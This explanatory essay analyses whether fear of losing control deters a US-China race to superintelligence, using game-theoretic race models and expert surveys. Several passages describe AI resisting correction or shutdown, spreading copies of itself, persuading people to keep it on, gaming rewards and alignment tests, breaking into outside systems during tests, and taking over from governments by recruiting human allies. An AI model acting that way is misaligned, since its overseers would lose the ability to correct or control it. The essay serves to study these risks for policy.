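# Military competition to develop superintelligence, and whether fear of its risks deters it

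## The two fears that pull states in opposite directions

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every strategically important field. Nobody has built it. The two countries at the forefront of AI, the United States and China, are nuclear-armed rivals, and strategists have begun to ask what happens if either government comes to see superintelligence as a way to gain a military advantage. Some of the people closest to the technology also warn that a superintelligence might escape human control, in which case a country would gain nothing by building it first.

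Suppose a defence minister hears two briefings on the same morning. The scientists in charge of the national AI project say they may be unable to control their next system, and they ask for a year to study it. Then the intelligence service reports that a rival's project is about six months behind. Which warning should carry more weight depends on things the minister cannot easily find out, such as how likely the system is to escape control, how much the rival would gain by finishing first, and whether the rival's own scientists have also asked for a year.

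RAND, an American policy research organisation, addressed both fears in a 2026 strategy paper. The paper's purpose, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, is to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage and ensure humanity's survival with agency". RAND advises spending money now to keep options open, including on tools to verify compliance with a future agreement between states, because nobody knows which course is best. This is sensible, but it leaves the minister's choice for later.

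### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a capable human, though definitions vary slightly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, uses each contributor's own definition. Most of these describe a system that performs a general range of important tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

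Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it would perhaps be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because an AGI could do the work of AI researchers and so help build its successor. That successor would be better at the same work and could build a better one still. Researchers call a rapid run of such cycles an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything, and that this will slow progress.

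The intelligence explosion matters to strategists because it could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, one large enough to overpower all rivals. In most military technologies, a country that is six months behind catches up or at least stays six months behind. If each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next, the gap could keep widening.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. A system could do this without being conscious or hostile if its goals conflicted with what people want and it was capable enough to achieve them despite opposition.

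In international relations, a security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, two neighbouring countries may both want to avoid war. One moves tanks to the border in case the other attacks. The neighbour can see the tanks but not the reason for them, so it moves up tanks of its own. Both are now less safe than before, though each acted only to protect itself.

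AI probably makes the dilemma worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike tanks, is hard to count, and that measurements of what a system can do are often wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so a state could prove its good intentions only by letting inspectors see its military and economic secrets. A data centre built for drug research and one built to train a superintelligence may look much the same from a satellite.

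### Three fears

Discussions of an AI race often run together three fears that have different objects and different effects.

Fear of losing to a rival pushes a state to develop superintelligence faster. This fear rests on the belief that coming second could mean subjection, and it grows with every report that the rival is close. It can also push a state towards violence. Rendall and colleagues note that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

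Fear of its own system pushes a state to slow down. This is called self-deterrence: a state holds back because of what its own weapon or system would do, not because a rival threatens it. For example, an army deters itself when it leaves its gas shells unfired because the wind may blow the gas back onto its own troops.

Fear of losing control can also give a state a reason to hurry. A rival's system could escape control too, and the harm would not stop at the rival's border. A minister who thinks the rival careless may therefore decide that the safest course is to finish first with a better-guarded system. AI companies reason this way about one another. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, remarked in 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place", which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the comments a critic held against the company. Its chief executive,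 Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled some of these matters better, but defended the underlying strategy, arguing that a developer that wants to raise the whole industry's standards has far more influence from the frontier. Believing in the danger therefore does not settle whether a developer, or a state, will slow down or speed up.

The remaining fear is of a rival's attack on the project, by sabotage, cyberattack or missile. A state that holds back for this reason is deterred in the ordinary sense, because a rival's threat has convinced it that going ahead would do it more harm than good. This fear pushes a state to slow down, or at least to avoid seeming close to a breakthrough. But a state could instead harden or hide its AI facilities, which Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND collection, lists among the ways to ward off an attack. It may then carry on at full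 speed somewhere harder to watch. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whatever its real state. So the state ahead may have to fear an attack simply because the state behind is afraid of losing.

The same event can weaken one of these and strengthen the other. If researchers found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, self-deterrence would fade, since the frontrunner would have less to fear from its own system. But the laggard would probably become more afraid, and so more likely to attack, because a superintelligence that obeys its owner is a better weapon than one that might not. The two also need to be separated when weighing evidence. If a state slowed its project because it expected missiles, the slowdown would not show whether the risk of losing control restrains anyone.

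How the fears combine also depends on what each side expects of the other. Theorists commonly describe this with two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too.

### Why loss of control is taken seriously, and by whom

The technical worry is that training may give an AI system goals its developers didn't intend. Developers reward behaviour that looks right, but the reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour later. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction. Rendall and colleagues set out this argument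 and consider it a fallacy that people could always switch a superintelligence off, since it could spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it on.

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,778 people in October 2023. One version of the question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Another version was specifically about disaster caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%.

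A mean three times the median indicates that a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. The results also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% to a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the audience and the researchers partly to the kind of person who attends such an event. Scientific American criticized the researchers' survey under the headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But researchers who publish in machine learning are not necessarily experts on this danger. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many highly skilled AI experts had had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

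The survey is also old by the standards of the field. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. By November 2026, some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the defence news site Defense One.

The starkest recent warning came that same month from Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He once led OpenAI's alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In lectures in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in control, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put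 the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but hoped it was lower because governments might intervene. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

Christiano also doubted that governments could easily recover from a late start. He said an AI system working against them could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims off against one another (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether an AI was causing the trouble or a government was abusing one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and the host of the lectures, had said in September that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, 2026, *Top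 AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, took a calmer view of the systems that existed in mid-2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

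Christiano and METR disagree less than they seem to, because METR judged the models of July 2026, while Christiano was talking about the months and years after November. The models' limited capability is also only a temporary reassurance, since AI developers are working to make them more capable. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research.

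The political scientist James Fearon is among the outright doubters. He asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the danger is possible and gives ministers no estimate of its probability.

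No one can measure the risk of losing control of an AI system in a way that all sides would accept. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls the science of this risk "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the tests. There have been warning signs. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. But experts can interpret such incidents either as early signs of worse to come or as the result of a faulty test. This puts the minister's scientists at a disadvantage to the intelligence service, which can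 point to a rival's latest model as evidence.

### Arming with AI is not the same as racing to superintelligence

In a race, rivals speed up development because each fears the other will finish first, and they give up some safety to do so. Much of what newspapers call an AI arms race is instead the adoption of today's AI in weapons and military planning. An army that buys software to pick out vehicles in drone footage or schedule supply convoys is using narrow AI, which works only within a particular domain. Buying it may bring the army no closer to superintelligence.

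Narrow military AI has dangers of its own. It can shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and in the extreme case a government might let it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several states have given assurances that they will not do this, but Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that every nuclear power would refrain, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. These dangers exist even if the AI stays under its developers' control, because it could misread a radar signal or an enemy could fool it.

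A race to superintelligence would very likely speed up military adoption of AI, as Rendall and colleagues argue, but rapid adoption does not show that a state is racing to superintelligence. A state might fill its army with drones because they are cheap, and have no interest in superintelligence. Another might pursue superintelligence through private companies that sell little to the armed forces. Rendall and colleagues think a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, while China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Even specialists use "race" to mean several things. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, for example, count five separate AI races between the two countries.

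The line is not clear, because the same general-purpose model can write commercial software and help military staff make plans, and money spent on either use may pay for the next model. Still, the number of drones or defence contracts is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. Better evidence would be a government pushing its developers to build more general and more capable systems, citing a rival's progress as the reason, and letting them skip safety work to save time.

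## When equal rivals race: two simple games

Whether it makes sense for a government to give up safety for speed depends partly on what its rival does. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, where each side's result depends on the other's choice. Much of the disagreement about whether fear can restrain an AI race is about which of two simple games the race resembles.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both talk, each gets two. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other gets three years. Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and serve two years when they could have served one. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950. In the AI version, racing corresponds to talking, and holding back corresponds to staying silent.

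In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing, so each prefers to hunt the stag only if the other will too. The game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither hunter can do better by changing course alone. In one, both hunt the stag, and in the other, both hunt hares. Both hunters prefer the first, but they will reach it only if each trusts the other to help.

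### RAND's model of 2025

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out a small model that can produce either game. Two equal countries choose, once and at the same moment, between a cautious programme and an accelerated one that moves resources away from safety. The cautious programme still aims at AGI, so choosing it means holding back rather than stopping. Exactly one country will get AGI first. Four numbers settle the rest:

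- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons, and war between great powers.
- x is the chance that a cautious country still finishes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than 0.5. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.

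A country's expected payoff is then as follows.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is cautious | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that accelerates raises its own chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, but brings the cost c on itself and its rival. Subtracting the top left-hand entry from the one below it shows that accelerating pays only if

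(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. If it is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises the chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%, and finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second. The dividing line is therefore 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the danger is mild, with c = 1, the payoffs are these, with State 1's first in each cell:

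| c = 1 | State 2 cautious | State 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 cautious | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| State 1 accelerates | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. State 1 prefers 6.6 to 6 if its rival is cautious, and 5 to 3.4 if its rival accelerates. State 2 reasons in the same way, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. Now let the danger be greater, with c = 3:

| c = 3 | State 2 cautious | State 2 accelerates |
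|---|---|---|
| State 1 cautious | 6, 6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| State 1 accelerates | 4.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

If its rival is cautious, State 1 now does better by being cautious too, with a payoff of 6 rather than 4.6, so mutual caution has become stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to accelerate gets 3 by accelerating and only 1.4 by being cautious.

### Why fear cannot support a lone pause

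If State 2 accelerates, State 1 gains 1.6 by accelerating too. This is true in both tables, however large c is. Once the rival is racing, a country bears the shared danger whatever it does, so c appears in both of its possible payoffs and doesn't affect the choice. In this model, a minister who is terrified of losing control should therefore make the same choice as one who doesn't believe in the danger, if both are sure that the rival is racing.

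Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory on this cancellation. The model covers the last stage of a race, when a country must decide whether to deploy its AGI before its rival does. If the system stays under control, the country that deploys it takes nearly everything. If it escapes, both countries are ruined. Suppose that deployment costs 1, the chance of keeping control is 50%, and the loser gets nothing. Going first is then better than going second if AGI is worth more than 2, whether the loss from ruin is 10 or 1,000. But going first has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 12 when the loss is 10, or more than 1,002 when the loss is 1,000. The range between 2 and this higher threshold widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan calls it the "suicide region" because a rational government in that range deploys a system that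 it expects to do it more harm than good.

Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently. Waiting does not protect a country from a rival's runaway AI, but a country that refrains from a nuclear first strike normally survives. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason it therefore has to wait.

This result is narrow because Tan's equation only compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. It leaves out the possibility that both wait. Tan accepts that RAND's model describes the choice before a race has begun, whereas the cancellation applies to a race already under way. The two models are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that maintaining a pause is much easier than restoring one after a race has begun.

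The RAND payoffs also determine how much trust a pause requires. If the rival accelerates, a cautious country loses 1.6 by holding back. If the rival also holds back, the cautious country gains c − 1.6. Caution is therefore better on average when the chance that the rival will hold back is greater than 1.6 divided by c. With c = 2, the country must be more than 80% sure that its rival will hold back. This threshold falls to about 53% with c = 3 and 10% with c = 16. A country that fears the risks more needs less trust, but one with no trust at all will race however large c is. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

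Shrinking the prize would help too. If the winner handed 2 of its 10 points to the loser, making the payoffs 8 and 4, the dividing line would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and even the mild danger of c = 1 would make the game a stag hunt. Tan also recommends sharing the prize. But a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, and nobody could enforce it.

### Why a near finish makes a pause harder to keep

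Governments can change their minds from year to year, and repetition often helps people cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating. Two players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma with no known last round can cooperate throughout if they care enough about the future. But the race to AGI does have a last round, although nobody knows which it will be. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the countries choose again in every round, with probability p that AGI does not arrive in that round. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI.

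Suppose both countries hold back on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. For simplicity, assume the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. With c = 1, keeping the bargain is worth 6. A country that breaks it gets one round's head start, worth 1.6 if AGI arrives in that round. After that the race is even, and each country loses 1 whenever AGI arrives. Breaking the bargain is therefore worth 5 + 1.6p, where p is the chance that AGI arrives in the next round. The bargain holds if p is below 62.5% and fails if p is above it. For example, breaking the bargain is worth 5.32 when p is 20% and 6.28 when p is 80%.

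Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can sustain a pause while AGI seems distant. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats may win before its rival can retaliate. A round in this game represents the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. If inspectors could detect cheating within weeks, AGI would be unlikely to arrive in that time, and a pause could last much later into the race than if detection took two years.

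Interim returns can also hold a pause together without any threat. Suppose that each country must commit itself to one programme until AGI arrives, and let m be the amount per round by which a country earns more under mutual caution than it would by accelerating alone. Mutual caution is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < m.

With c = 1, the one-off gain from accelerating against a cautious rival (the second bracket) is 0.6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns, and an m of about 0.07 is enough to sustain mutual caution. If the chance is 90%, m must be more than 5.4. But m could also be negative, because a country that accelerates may take its rival's customers for ordinary AI. Mutual caution would then fail however far away AGI was.

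In the stag hunt, a nearer AGI has the opposite effect. With c = 3, the bracket is −1.4, so a country that accelerates alone expects to lose when AGI arrives. The sooner AGI arrives, the less any interim gains from accelerating can make up for that loss. Abraham and colleagues list a distant AGI among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but this follows from their formula only where the temptation to race is greater than the fear.

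### How likely must disaster be?

The RAND model combines danger into a single number, so it doesn't show the probability of catastrophe separately, which is what people usually argue about. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, adds that probability to the game. The essay is a reply to two writers who think a pause is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable, because a country a few months behind might stay behind for good. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no guide, since a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concluded that a pause would make sense only if the probability of doom were "well north of 50%".

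In the essay's model, either country can build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. Winning with a controlled system is worth W, and losing to a rival's controlled system costs the same amount. If the winner's system escapes control, which happens with probability P(doom), each country loses D. A country that builds while its rival pauses can therefore expect

(1 − P(doom)) × W − P(doom) × D.

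This is less than 0, the payoff for pausing, when P(doom) is greater than W/(W + D). The game is a stag hunt above that threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it. If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is ninety-nine times as bad.

In the survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that believed the median would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that believed the mean would be in a stag hunt. At 5%, doom would have to be more than nineteen times as bad for the game to be a stag hunt. The survey question was not about a race, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that expert estimates fall on both sides of the threshold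 between the two games.

The essay's case against Ash seems right, but Aschenbrenner is harder to answer because his argument includes the fear that others will break out, and that fear can start a race in a stag hunt too. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a probability of 20%. A country that is certain its rival will pause will also pause. But if the rival builds, the country does better to build as well, because it then has an even chance of being the winner and the risk of doom is the same either way. Pausing is its better choice only if it is at least about 44% sure that the rival will pause. The essay correctly notes that the size of the loss from coming second never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but a bigger loss does raise the trust required. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the country would have to be about 62% sure.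 A later section considers whether losing would be anything like that bad. The essay itself identifies verification and assurance as the hard part.

A further model from RAND, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which worsens the rivalry. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues on the main point, that shared danger is what can make restraint rational, but is less hopeful that repeated play helps.

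### What the games assume

The claim that fear cannot make a country pause alone assumes that one country racing is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limitations. Suppose instead that the danger lowers each country's payoff by 3 if one country accelerates and by 5 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then gets 1.4 by holding back and only 1 by joining in. Holding back is now best whatever the rival does, so fear alone is enough to deter racing. In general, pausing alone makes sense if the second racer lowers each country's payoff by more than a further 1.6.

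Nobody knows whether a second racer would add that much risk, though the answer matters a good deal to whether pausing is the better choice. The essay assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system matters. In the discussion below the essay, its author conceded that if a loser's uncontrolled system could also cause doom, pausing could become the best choice whatever the rival does, at least when the risk is high. Two closely matched projects that cut corners might well be more dangerous than one with a comfortable lead.

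Another assumption is that both countries see the same danger. Suppose one government puts c at 1 and the other at 3. The calmer government accelerates whatever the other does, and the more frightened one, if it knows this, accelerates too, so the less worried government determines what both do. They will also race, although both would rather pause, if both put c at 3 but each mistakenly believes that the other puts it at 1. Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so the two governments are also unlikely to agree on the prize.

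The most awkward disagreement is over who is safer. If a country thinks that it has a 60% chance of keeping control and its rival only 50%, the danger is no longer the same whoever wins. It believes that going first cuts the chance of ruin by ten percentage points, which is worth 1 if ruin is a loss of 10, and 100 if ruin is a loss of 1,000. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". The more such a country fears catastrophe, the more eager it is to finish first. Two rivals can both think this way, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

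The models also treat each government as one rational actor that directs its companies. In the RAND collection on the AGI race, Kreps observes that companies lead much of the most advanced work, and that their timelines and incentives can differ from those of governments. A company may gain much of the benefit of winning while the rest of the world bears most of the danger, so it can be in a prisoner's dilemma while its government is in a stag hunt. Leaders may also have personal stakes. A reader of the August 2026 essay objected that superintelligence could let a person in power live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. The essay's author replied that government leaders probably don't take this into account, although heads of AI companies might.

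Companies' written policies, on the other hand, look rather like moves in a stag hunt, with each company prepared to be careful if the others are. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, points out in the same collection that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as of 2025, allowed each company to relax its safeguards if others did so.

The last main assumption is that speed adds danger, and Brundage thinks it plainly does. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model. Brundage grants that better testing procedures explain some of this change, but not all of it, since companies still released models with faults they could easily have found.

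Kreps disputes the assumption. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have and may assume the worst. Faster progress would shorten that period, and AGI could help leaders foresee how a crisis might unfold. If she is right, accelerating lowers one part of c, the risk of war through miscalculation. But she assumes that rivals can observe one another's progress moderately well, and she admits that a state which opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, much further off than many experts now expect. Her argument gives little reason to think that accelerating would reduce the risk of losing control, which is the part of c that less testing increases.

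Speed may also be less useful than it is in the models. Abraham and colleagues mention that hasty development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down. In the worked example, if accelerating raised the chance of finishing first only from 50% to 55%, the dividing line would fall from 1.6 to 0.4, so a much smaller danger would make mutual caution stable. Tan doubts that accidents would encourage caution, because a disaster short of extinction would leave the winner's prize as large as before. But even with the prize unchanged, a backlash could encourage caution by changing the odds of winning it.

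Finally, all these games assume equal rivals, which is seldom realistic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds a variable for the size of the lead, because a frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a rival that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

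## When one rival is ahead, or unsure of its position

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of a race between unequal rivals. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. For example, a team with a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.5, which beats the 0.3 scored by a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of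 0.9.

Teams' capabilities range from 0 to µ, and skill matters more when µ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which changes the winner of few races when µ is 10 but many when µ is 1. Enmity, written e, is how much teams mind losing to one another. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

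In the model, a larger lead lets the frontrunner choose a higher safety level without being overtaken. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the frontrunner leads by Δ and chooses safety level s. The laggard can win only by cutting its own safety level to just under s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it lets the frontrunner win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5, the frontrunner can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. If e = 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

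### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
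| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams makes the race safer, while more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

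The race is safest when teams don't know their own strength, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result or only make a certain victory more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, even a strong team takes risks when a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". The last row of the table is an exception because, when enmity is low, a team that can see it is well behind has little reason to gamble.

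In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's score is higher than the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where exp(x) means the number 2.718… raised to the power x, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows, even a tiny difference in score settles it, so cutting corners pays better and the race usually becomes more dangerous.

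Publishing capabilities reduces competition if rivals turn out to be far apart, but leads them to cut corners if they turn out to be close. The second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, with two states and an enmity of 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. They infer that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will pay off, and that secrecy may be safer near the end.

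The paper illustrates this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping to discourage the United States. The United States could not check the boast, and its Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. It hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Sputnik satellite, also launched in 1957, was public proof that the two countries were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but there is only about one for each combination of gap size and secrecy, so they are a weak test of it. The missile race was also partly a contest to build more missiles rather than to invent something new.

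Information about a rival's progress is different from information about whether the rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each finds out slowly, they may race until a disaster happens. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, though very fast detection removes this problem. In practice, it would be hard to provide one kind of information without the other, because an inspector who confirms that a project has stopped will probably also learn how far it had got.

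Even a safety warning can speed up a rival. Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Defenders can use the warning to protect themselves, but a competitor may take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and start its next training run sooner. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reward for publishing is fewer accidents, its warnings lower the overall risk even though they speed up the rival. A government would send a similar signal if it announced a pause because its own system had frightened it.

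### A model with a frontrunner and a laggard

In Armstrong's model a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Edward Roussel and colleagues allow it to be much worse in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, their May 2026 paper on a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. Five quantities determine what they should do:

- Δ is the capability gap, or the size of the frontrunner's lead.
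- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost to both states of an uncontrolled superintelligence. At C = 2, it is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty.
- s is the safety level of a racing state. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, so a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1.

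The parameter σ is better understood as the amount of luck in the race. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their formula, which is the same one Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with σ equal to 1/m.

Let F be the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, which is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), and let L be the laggard's chance, 1 − F. Let B be (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much a state gains in speed by racing against a paused rival. The model then has four thresholds:

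- The frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses when C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1.
- The laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses when C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × F − 1.
- The frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races when C is at least sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.
- The laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races when C is at least sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × F − 1.

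Each state's thresholds depend on its rival's chance of winning, because a state that would probably win anyway has little to gain by hurrying. A lead therefore lowers the thresholds of the state that is ahead and raises its rival's.

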